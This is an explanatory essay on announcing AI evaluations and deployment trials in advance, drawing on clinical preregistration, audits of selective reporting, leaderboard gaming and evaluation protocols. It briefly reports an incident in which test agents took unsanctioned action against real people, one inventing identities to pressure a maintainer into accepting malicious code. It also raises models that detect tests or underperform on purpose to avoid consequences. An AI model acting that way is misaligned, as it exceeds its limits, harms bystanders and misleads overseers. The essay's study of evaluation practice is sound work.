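# Whether AI evaluations and deployment trials should be announced in advance

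## What can be announced, and to whom

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A deployment trial is a limited use of an AI system on real people in real conditions, to learn how it performs. Companies and governments use both to decide whether to release, restrict or use a model. Whoever runs one must decide beforehand how much to say, and to whom. Advance notice is any information given out before a test or trial, from one line in a press release to the complete list of questions.

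### Evaluations and the people who run them

The simplest kind of evaluation resembles a school exam. The evaluator (the person or body running the test) gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores the answers, often using a second language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls each question or task a test item in its *Best Practice* (2026).

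A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with its own scoring method, which different evaluators can run on different models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much this way. An evaluation may draw on several benchmarks or none. The International Network, however, calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", while noting that others call it a benchmark.

Tests of hacking ability are less like exams. Many use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into over many steps without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol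 never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do but are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

The developers that build AI models run many evaluations themselves. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, lists three other kinds of evaluator: third-party firms, government agencies and independent researchers. One third-party firm, the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39% of the firm's "Hard" hacking challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

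Government agencies often test AI models before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this under agreements with developers. Its parent agency, NIST, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Pre-deployment testing is voluntary in Britain too, though the AI minister declined in August 2026 to rule out legislation, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). An agency that depends on a developer for access cannot keep the test secret from that developer. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can open an account and test it without telling the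 developer.

### What rests on the results

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is a recent example of an evaluation informing a decision. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet tighter security requirements, and promised tests with government agencies.

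Four weeks later OpenAI released the model, now rated Critical, with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers readers to the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report how it was tested and what the tests found. A reader who knew only where the threshold was could not have predicted that crossing it would lead to extra controls and a release.

Outside evaluators' findings influence similar choices. AISI tests models before and after deployment, and developers use the results to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

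### Deployment trials

Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, that too much emphasis on testing before release leaves blind spots that emerge only under realistic use or over long interactions. A deployment trial is one way to investigate them. A hospital, police force or city uses the system for a limited time or in a limited area, then decides whether to extend the use, change it or stop. The organisation running the trial is usually considering adopting the system, but the people affected may never have volunteered, and the trial can have real consequences for them.

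Laboratory tests sometimes reach outsiders as well. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The software maintainers did not know that a test was under way. AISI found no resulting harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most evaluations around the start of October under tighter controls.

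### Seven separate disclosures

"Announcing a test" can mean any of the following, and a tester can make one of these disclosures without the others.

- That the test will happen. For an unreleased model this already gives something away, because it tells competitors that the model exists.
- Its date, or the period during which it will run.
- Its method: what the evaluator wants to measure, which tools and settings the model gets, whether its safeguards are on, and how the evaluator will score the outcome.
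- Its items, meaning the actual questions, tasks or target networks. Items that an evaluator keeps from developers and the public, so that nobody can train on them, are private test items.
- The result that would count as a failure. In a test for dangerous abilities a high score is the bad result, so a developer hoping to pass wants its model to do poorly. The line also needs a rule for uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If the announced line is 80%, that model is above it on the raw score, but the interval includes values on both sides.
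- What follows from a failure: a delay, a repair and a second test, a restricted release, or nothing at all.
- A promise to publish whatever the tester finds, including results that embarrass the tester or the developer.

The US government has made public that it has a process for testing AI models' hacking abilities, but the process itself is classified. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build this process and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so crossing the threshold does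 not by itself block a release. Officials had completed the voluntary framework by early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

### Six recipients

A tester can announce a plan to the public, or tell only the people affected, the developer, or a regulator with powers over the developer or the trial. The tester can also file the plan in a confidential register, which time-stamps it and keeps it closed until later. Registering a plan before collecting any data, whether openly or in confidence, is called preregistration. The people affected have more at stake than the general public, but few of them will read an institute's website, so they may also need a letter or a sign at the door.

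The sixth recipient is the model being tested. Test items can enter its training data or be accessible to it during the test, which evaluators call contamination. The wording of a prompt can also reveal that it is part of a test. A model that can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

Existing advice on disclosure mostly concerns reports written after a test, but it sorts readers into similar groups. ISED separates the public from trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies, and from developers, who may need details of vulnerabilities to fix them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests that has one tier of information for the public, one for trusted expert networks and one that stays private.

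Information announced to one group can reach others. Anything announced to the public also reaches the developer, and it may enter the training data of later models, since, as ISED points out, it is hard to keep any public information out of that data.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in eight weeks. A government institute gets early access, with the safeguards off, and plans a two-week test of the model's cyber capability. The test consists of 40 short hacking tasks, which the institute wrote and has shown to nobody, and ten attempts at a cyber range. The model fails if it takes over the range without human help in three or more attempts. The developer has agreed that if the model fails, it will delay the release until stronger safeguards have passed a second test. The institute intends to publish the result either way.

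The model passes, and the developer releases it. A city housing office then tries it for three months in two of its six districts. Tenants report repairs by phone or on a web form, the model ranks each report as urgent or routine, and staff work through the reports in that order. Surveyors later check a sample and judge which reports were urgent. The city will end the trial if the model ranked more than one in fifty of those urgent reports as routine.

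The institute and the city each have seven things they could announce and six possible recipients. Who gains, and who could adapt, changes from one pairing to the next:

| Disclosure | Public and people affected | Regulator or confidential register | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it will happen, and when | Tenants gain time to object or to ask for a human. Housing staff could take unusual care for three months. | A regulator gains time to step in. The tested parties could adapt only after a leak. | The institute gains access and technical help. The developer could tune the model for those weeks. | The tester gains little. The model could behave differently on the day. |
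| Method | Outside experts gain a chance to spot flaws. Tenants could learn which words make a repair "urgent". | Later readers gain a check on changes of method. Few others could adapt. | The institute gains corrections to its set-up. The developer could train for that type of task. | Bystanders gain if the prompt sets limits on the agent. The model could recognise the format. |
| Items | Other researchers gain a test they can repeat. Any developer could train on it. | An auditor gains proof that nobody swapped the items. Anyone with access could pass them on. | The developer gains a chance to dispute faulty items. It could also fix those cases alone. | Nobody gains. The model could reproduce memorised answers. |
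| Failing result and what follows | Everyone gains a standard to hold the tester to. The developer could aim just inside the line. | A regulator gains proof that the line stayed put. Few others could adapt. | The developer gains time to prepare safeguards. It could train the model to score low. | Nobody gains. The model could underperform to avoid the consequence. |
| Promise to publish | Readers gain a claim to the bad results. A wary developer could stay away from a voluntary test. | The keeper of the register gains grounds to chase missing results. The tester could delay. | The developer gains clear terms. It could bargain over them. | Nobody gains much, and the model has little to adapt to. |

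### Two opposed effects

Announcing a test in advance makes it harder for the tester to change the criteria afterwards, and it informs the people affected. If the institute has published a threshold of three and the model takes over the range in four of the ten attempts, the institute cannot raise the threshold to five without readers noticing. The city also cannot quietly narrow its published definition of an urgent repair once the surveyors' figures come in. A tenant who hears about the trial in time can complain to a councillor or ask that a person read the report about the broken boiler.

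The same notice gives a developer that knows the method and the threshold for failing weeks to prepare. The housing office's staff, whose work will be observed alongside the model's, can prepare too. Some of that preparation is welcome. If the developer builds better safeguards for every user because a test is coming, the public is safer before the test begins. Preparation is a problem when it changes the score but not ordinary behaviour, for instance if the developer trains the model to fail at tasks that resemble the institute's while it keeps the underlying skill.

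Binding the tester to a plan also requires less advance disclosure than informing the people it affects. To bind the institute, somebody only needs to be able to prove later what the plan was. A sealed commitment, a record that fixes a plan at a certain date but keeps its contents hidden until later, would make this possible without telling the developer anything. It would not help the tenants, who cannot object to a plan they have not seen.

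## How registering a study limits selective reporting

Medicine and psychology have long experience of making researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. This is meant to limit selective reporting, in which researchers publish the favourable results and leave out the others. *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* states that scientists have wide latitude to report selectively because they choose which hypotheses, variables and analyses a paper will mention.

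Some of the selection happens while the study is running. A researcher may drop a few participants whose results don't fit, stop recruiting once the results look good, or try several statistical models and keep the one that gives the best result. Psychologists call this p-hacking, after the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". A researcher can also look at the data, think of a hypothesis that fits, and write the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek et al., 2017) calls this postdiction, as opposed to prediction.

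### Why many analyses produce false positives

Suppose a team tests a heart drug that does nothing, and measures ten outcomes, such as strokes, weight and blood pressure. At the 5% level, each analysis has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. If there are k analyses and they are independent of each other, the chance that all of them correctly show no effect is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

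1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

The chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one analysis, 23% for five independent analyses, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Outcomes in a real trial overlap, since a patient who has a stroke is also more likely to die, so the true chance is usually lower, but it is still well above 5% if the team has many outcomes to choose from. About half of the false positives will make the drug look harmful, and a team that wants good news will ignore those. The chance of at least one false positive in the drug's favour is 40% for 20 independent analyses.

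Readers can correct for multiple analyses if they know how many the team ran. With 20 analyses, they can ignore any p-value above 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20, and the overall chance of a false positive falls to just under 5%. But if a paper mentions only one analysis, readers can't tell from the paper whether the team ran one or 20.

### From plan to published report

Registration gives readers a dated record to compare with the paper. It works in five steps.

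1. The researchers write the plan. A good one states the hypothesis, the primary outcome (the measure on which the study will stand or fall), the number of participants, the rule for stopping, the grounds for excluding anyone's data, and the statistical analysis.
2. They lodge it with a register, which stamps the date on it. If they amend the entry later, the register should keep the old version.
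3. They collect the data.
4. They report the result for everything in the plan, including the outcomes that showed nothing.
5. They declare whatever they changed, and preferably why.

The fifth step matters because plans go wrong for innocent reasons. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) quotes a team that planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake, and said so in the paper, so readers could not be misled. An undeclared change, even a sensible one, misleads readers because they will assume that the team followed the plan.

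### Trial registers, preregistration and registered reports

Clinical trial registration is the oldest of the arrangements now in wide use. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers enter a trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes. From July 2005, a committee of leading medical editors refused to publish unregistered trials. Researchers do not have to register their statistical analysis, so they can keep to their registered outcome and still choose among ways of analysing it.

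In psychology, preregistration is mostly voluntary. Researchers post their plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework, where they can keep it private for a time. The plan is usually meant to cover the analysis as well as the outcomes. Usually nobody reviews it before the study starts.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the study's plan before the results exist. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe two stages of peer review. In the first, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish whatever the study finds, provided that the researchers follow the plan. In the second, reviewers check the finished paper against the plan. *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013, but Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) trace a prototype to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson set it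 up at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

The journal's promise to publish the paper whatever the result addresses a problem that ordinary preregistration does not. A researcher can preregister a study, follow the plan, find no effect, and then fail to get the paper published or never write it. The literature as a whole may therefore be too favourable even if each published paper is honest.

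### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large trials from before and after registration became compulsory. The 55 trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, and all were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

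Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the drug had a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Teams free to pick their headline results afterwards might have presented those 12 trials as successes, which would have brought the later success rate close to the earlier one.

Selective reporting probably doesn't explain all of the earlier successes, though, and some of those treatments probably did work. If none of the 30 treatments had worked, each team would have had to choose from about 33 independent outcomes to have a 57% chance of finding a favourable result by luck. Three of the earlier successes also had death from any cause as their primary outcome, which is hard to redefine after the fact.

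The larger difficulty is that all the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. NHLBI staff took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Medical journals were also tightening their other reporting rules. Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations and found that registration was the most strongly associated with the decline, but they say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

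In this comparison, "registered" also means only that a trial was registered before publication, not necessarily before it began. Kaplan and Irvin list 12 of the 25 later trials as having received their first funding before 1997, when the law creating the register was passed, so those teams cannot have registered before their projects started.

### Positive results in psychology

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of registered reports. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) explain that the ordinary papers were a random sample of 152 that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis". They add that Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which may partly explain why the figure for ordinary papers was so high.

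Van den Akker and colleagues studied ordinary preregistration, excluding registered reports. They matched each of 193 preregistered studies to an unregistered one that was published in the same year and cited much of the same literature. They had predicted that preregistered studies would have a lower share of positive results, but the average was 69%, against 68% in the others. The estimate is imprecise, as its 99% confidence interval is compatible with a true figure for preregistered studies of about 55% to 79%. Preregistered studies were larger, with a median sample of 216 against 116, and 55% of them had based the sample size on a calculation of statistical power, against 23% of the others.

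The two comparisons may indicate that the journal's early promise to publish matters more than the time stamp. Evidence on unpublished trials fits this reading. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones. However, the two comparisons also used different methods. Scheel and colleagues coded one central hypothesis per paper, while van den Akker and colleagues counted many lesser results in each unregistered study.

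Neither comparison can show whether registration had an effect. Researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful to begin with. They may also choose a registered report for a risky idea because a null result would otherwise be hard to publish. An experiment to test the effect would assign scientists to different rules, including one that required them to publish all their work as registered reports, and then track which theories lasted. Nobody can run that experiment, and *scientific reform* concludes that causal claims about the effect of registration on research quality are practically impossible to establish.

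### What auditors found when they compared papers with plans

Auditors can check whether researchers followed their stated plans, and compliance has been poor. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan or register entry from before the trial began. They counted a change as correctly reported if the paper declared it.

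Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the papers had breached.

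These figures count breaches of the reporting rules, many of which may have made no difference to a trial's conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 27 such audits, in which the typical audit found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of the audits checked the direction of the changes, which favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials.

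Psychologists have done no better. Claesen and colleagues looked at the first studies to carry a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. Of the 27 they could compare with their plans, two had followed the plan completely, one declared every deviation, and 24 had at least one undeclared deviation, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. When contacted, some researchers said that reviewers had asked for the change, and others thought the detail too trivial to mention. The sample was small and preregistration was new to psychologists at the time. But *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, which audited a handful of papers, found that only 28% either kept to the plan or declared every deviation.

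### What a register cannot do

A vague plan does little to limit selective reporting. Claesen and colleagues had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans they started with. For four of these, they could not establish which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those included no statistical analysis at all. Among the remaining 27, the vaguer plans were harder to violate, because Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt wherever the paper was compatible with the plan. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found less p-hacking in papers whose authors had registered a full analysis plan, but not in papers whose authors had registered without one.

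A time stamp shows when researchers lodged a plan, but not whether they had already seen the data. Teams behind many of the older heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov only after publishing the results. A reader who noticed only that an entry existed would wrongly credit those teams with registering in advance. To avoid this mistake, a reader needs the date on which data collection began as well as the date of the plan.

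Researchers can also register a trial and never post what they found. Among completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that started before 2007, the share with posted results ranged from 8.7% to 24.5% depending on the year, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*. It rose to 36% for trials starting in 2007, around the time the website began to accept results. Some of the missing results will have appeared in journals. Because the trials were registered, outsiders can at least count those with no posted results.

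Checking a paper against its registration takes work that few people have a reason to do. Each trial in the COMPare audit took between one and seven hours to assess, and a second researcher and then a senior academic reviewed the coding. Most readers will see that a paper mentions registration and won't check further.

### A retracted paper on replicability

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that appeared to show how well such practices work. Four laboratories made new discoveries in the social and behavioural sciences and then tried to replicate them, using large samples, shared materials and preregistration. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited the rigorous methods. When other researchers later tried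 to replicate findings from 164 social-science papers, about 49% held up, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, though the two projects measured success differently.

Protzko and colleagues stated that they had preregistered all their analyses, for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer found no plan for the analysis behind the paper's title. In a post on a statistics blog, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica (2023) described a similar search of the project's online files, which found two documents. One, from 2018, set out an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and the other, from 2019, listed exploratory analyses that the paper did not use.

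The 2018 plan addressed a different question. The project grew out of a 2012 meeting with researchers into extrasensory perception, who had noticed that promising findings faded when people tried to repeat them. The Center for Open Science's *the decline effect*, written by one of the paper's authors before the retraction, says the team wanted to know whether this fading was inevitable. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, a critique of the paper, puts the hypothesis more pointedly, as the idea that merely studying a phenomenon could make it shrink. The data did not support it. The team moved most of those results to the supplement and built the article around replicability, which they had not planned to measure.

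The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cited the missing preregistration, the misstated hypotheses, and measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data. Jessica (2024), who had served as a reviewer in the investigation, agreed with the retraction in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. One reader commented on the post that the same faults are common in papers that no journal retracts.

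The authors included a well-known investigator of other people's research practices and the head of the Center for Open Science, which runs the register that held the plans. Their expertise and good reputations did not prevent the false statement, and may even have helped it through peer review, since Jessica suspects that the reviewers saw less need to look up the plans of such authors. Because the plans were public and dated, two outside critics could show that the central analysis was missing from them. Until then, the claim of preregistration made the paper more persuasive than it deserved to be.

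### Whether registration improves a study

Devezer is also among the critics who doubt that preregistration makes research more rigorous. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, which she wrote with colleagues, argues that following a bad plan exactly will produce a bad answer, and that departing from the plan may avoid a statistical mistake. On this view, readers learn little about how far to trust a team's p-values from knowing whether it preregistered or deviated from its plan. Preregistration also cannot fix a confused theory or a poor measuring instrument.

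Rubin (2025) objects to the usual justification for registration, that it separates "confirmatory" from "exploratory" analyses. Neither statisticians nor philosophers of science have agreed on a formal definition of that distinction. *The torture of straw men*, a reply to Devezer and her colleagues, maintains that statistical theory can nevertheless distinguish foresight from data dredging.

Some defenders justify registration by what it tells the reader, and accept that it doesn't improve the study itself. A test is severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. Suppose two papers on different drugs both report a benefit with a p-value of 0.04. One team named its single analysis beforehand, so it had a 5% chance of a significant result if its drug did nothing. The other team chose the best of 20 independent analyses, which raised that chance to 64%. The first drug passed a much harder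 test, but readers can see that only if there is a record of the plan. A team can therefore depart from its plan without ruining the study, as long as it says what it changed.

Rubin argues that readers can judge a test without knowing when the researchers thought of their hypothesis, by asking how many different results the theory could have accommodated. This works when readers can see from the paper how flexible the theory is, but not when a team ran analyses it never mentioned, because readers can't count them. Readers don't need that count for an analysis that the team named in a specific plan and then carried out as written, because its chance of a false positive is still 5%, however many others the team tried.

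## Registering the plan of an AI evaluation

AI evaluators can report selectively in the same ways as medical researchers, and each extra attempt takes far less work. Repeating a failed drug trial takes years, but an evaluator who dislikes a model's score can reword the prompt and get a new score within minutes. Readers of the published report may never learn about the first score.

### Where an evaluator has room to choose

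*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that researchers can adjust until they like the result. The paper is mainly about behavioural experiments on language models, but evaluators face most of the same choices. Vaccaro also offers a template for a plan that settles these choices beforehand. The table shows six of them.

| Choice | How an evaluator could tilt the result | What the plan should fix |
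|---|---|---|
| Model version | Switch versions after seeing early results | The exact version and the date of access |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions until the score looks right | The full text, word for word |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are | Try several and keep the most flattering | Every value, including limits on the length of answers |
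| Retries | Ask again after some refusals or garbled answers but not others | The number of retries, and how refusals count |
| Scoring rule | Change what counts as correct after reading the answers | The rule, plus the version and prompt of any model that grades answers |
| Benchmarks to publish | Leave out those that went badly | The full list, with a commitment to report them all |

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. People guess a greater length for a river after thinking about 5,000 km than after thinking about 500 km. Vaccaro put five estimation questions to nine models from three families. She also used three versions each of the system prompt, the distance of the anchor and the way of presenting it, and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 combinations in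 total.

On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring, and human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that showed anchoring and report a robust finding across model families, or pick other combinations and conclude that language models are immune. However, each of the 2,430 results comes from a single question, so averages across all five questions would probably have varied less. Vaccaro takes no position on whether language models really show anchoring.

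Ordinary benchmarks leave developers fewer choices, because the questions and scoring method are fixed, but developers can still choose which benchmark results to publish. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found very little information on why developers had chosen the tests they reported, whether they had run others, or whether the test data overlapped with the training data. Developers usually included a benchmark because it was popular. Carro and colleagues give no counts, so their findings are an informed reading of a few documents rather than an audit.

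Reuel and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, that another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so a reader who suspects that a developer picked its best run usually has no second score to compare with the reported one.

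### The best of ten equally good variants

A developer can mislead readers without falsifying any score. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, and each would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. It tests each variant on 500 questions. By luck, a single score will typically miss 70% by about one standard error:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The best variant should therefore score about 73.2%, and a developer that publishes only this score gains 3 points that don't reflect better performance for users. A rival that tests a better model once, with a true score of 72%, will on average report a lower score. The first few variants add the most to the expected gain, which is 1.2 points with two variants and 3.8 with 20.

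The calculation assumes that chance affects each variant's score independently. If all ten answer the same 500 questions, an easy set will raise every score, and the gain from choosing the best will be smaller. The variants may also differ in quality, so the winner's lead may be only partly due to chance. The developer can separate the two effects by testing the winner again on new questions. In the example, its expected score would fall back to 70%.

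### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine a ranking that developers advertise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had privately tested many variants and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes in the same ranking.

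They also tried the method themselves. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that error. LMArena also denied having a secret policy, noting that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit several variants.

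The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Like the 500 new questions in the example above, the new votes correct the score, provided that readers wait for them before quoting it.

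Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. But once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever it is.

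### The six phases of PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, is the most detailed scheme for registering an evaluation as a whole. It has six phases.

1. Goals and objectives. The evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, what they will measure, and what would count as success, including how much uncertainty they will accept.
2. Evaluation design. They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis.
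3. Project plan. They write a timetable, list the resources and outputs, and circulate the plan for comment. At step 3.2 they lodge everything decided so far in a repository that time-stamps it.
4. Data collection. They run pilots, record any changes, and then carry out the full test.
5. Data analysis. They explore the data and adjust the analysis plan if they see unexpected patterns. Then they carry out the planned analysis and inspect any unusual results.
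6. Conclusions and review. They interpret the results and decide what to do next. At step 6.4 they add a final report to the registration, and explain every departure from the plan.

The invented institute from earlier, which planned ten attempts at a cyber range, would use step 3.2 to record and justify its threshold of three successes. It should also record how it will treat an attempt in which the range crashes. If the range crashes during a pilot and engineers repair it, the institute discloses this in the final report at step 6.4, so readers can check that nobody changed the threshold at the same time.

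The evaluators can keep the registration private, show it to a trusted third party or publish it. Carro and colleagues expect outside comment to discourage people from registering a test they have already run. If a reviewer asks for even a small change to the method, the old results no longer match the plan.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with one hypothetical case and five existing studies that they recast to fit it. These examples show that the protocol suits many kinds of evaluation, but not that evaluators who use it report less selectively. The protocol takes more work than reporting only at the end. They advise against it for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods, and recommend it where results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision. Both pieces of advice can apply to testing before a model's release,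 which is often very short and high-stakes.

### What the UK institute settles in advance

The UK's AI Security Institute deals with short deadlines by doing the planning before it receives the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes roughly its first year of work, staff write, review and approve the experiments before they begin setting up the model. They even draft the report of the results. The institute says that this "amounts to 'preregistration'". The plan has four parts:

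- the background, including the ways in which the model might cause harm
- the method, including the tasks, the scoring, the analysis, and the humans or older models that will serve as a comparison
- the procedure for elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools to get the best performance out of the model
- the general form of the results, including the headline claims that staff expect to make.

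The plan does not include the final prompts, set-up or model settings, which staff work out once they have access to the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, this makes sense because the institute wants to know the most that a determined criminal could get out of the model, and a criminal would also try many prompts. If the institute fixed one prompt before seeing the model, it might miss an ability that a better prompt would reveal.

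Trying many prompts can also inflate the score by luck, as with the ten variants. The institute guards against this by tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another, but this does not prevent the opposite error of understating the model's ability. A team that stops tuning early will report a weaker model than a team that tunes for another week, so the plan needs to say how much tuning to do. The institute also hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold, but had not yet done so at the time.

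The institute's plans are internal. Its research directors and outside advisers review them, which should catch mistakes and make it harder for staff to change their minds unnoticed. But the public cannot compare the plans with the reports the way the COMPare team did for clinical trials.

### Cheap reruns and secret pilots

If the model is already available, registering a plan before the reported study is weak evidence that the evaluator wrote the plan before seeing any results. An evaluator can run the whole study privately, register the version that worked, and then repeat it.

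For a related reason, John Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, doubt that registration is worth the trouble. In studies of people, the expense of each attempt discourages researchers from trying again until they get the result they want. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, Horton and his colleagues see little benefit in registering it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, since nothing else limits repeated attempts. Medical researchers already register meta-analyses, which combine the results of published trials and cost almost nothing to redo.

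Vaccaro's template addresses secret pilots by requiring researchers to state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. They must also confirm that they have not started collecting data. This helps honest researchers keep track of their attempts, and it lets readers discount a result that came from the best of fifteen prompts. Dishonest researchers can lie, though others could discover the lie from their logs. Vaccaro is right, in the reply to Horton and colleagues, that researchers need some restraint, but registering a study of an existing model is a weak one.

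### Registering a study for the next model

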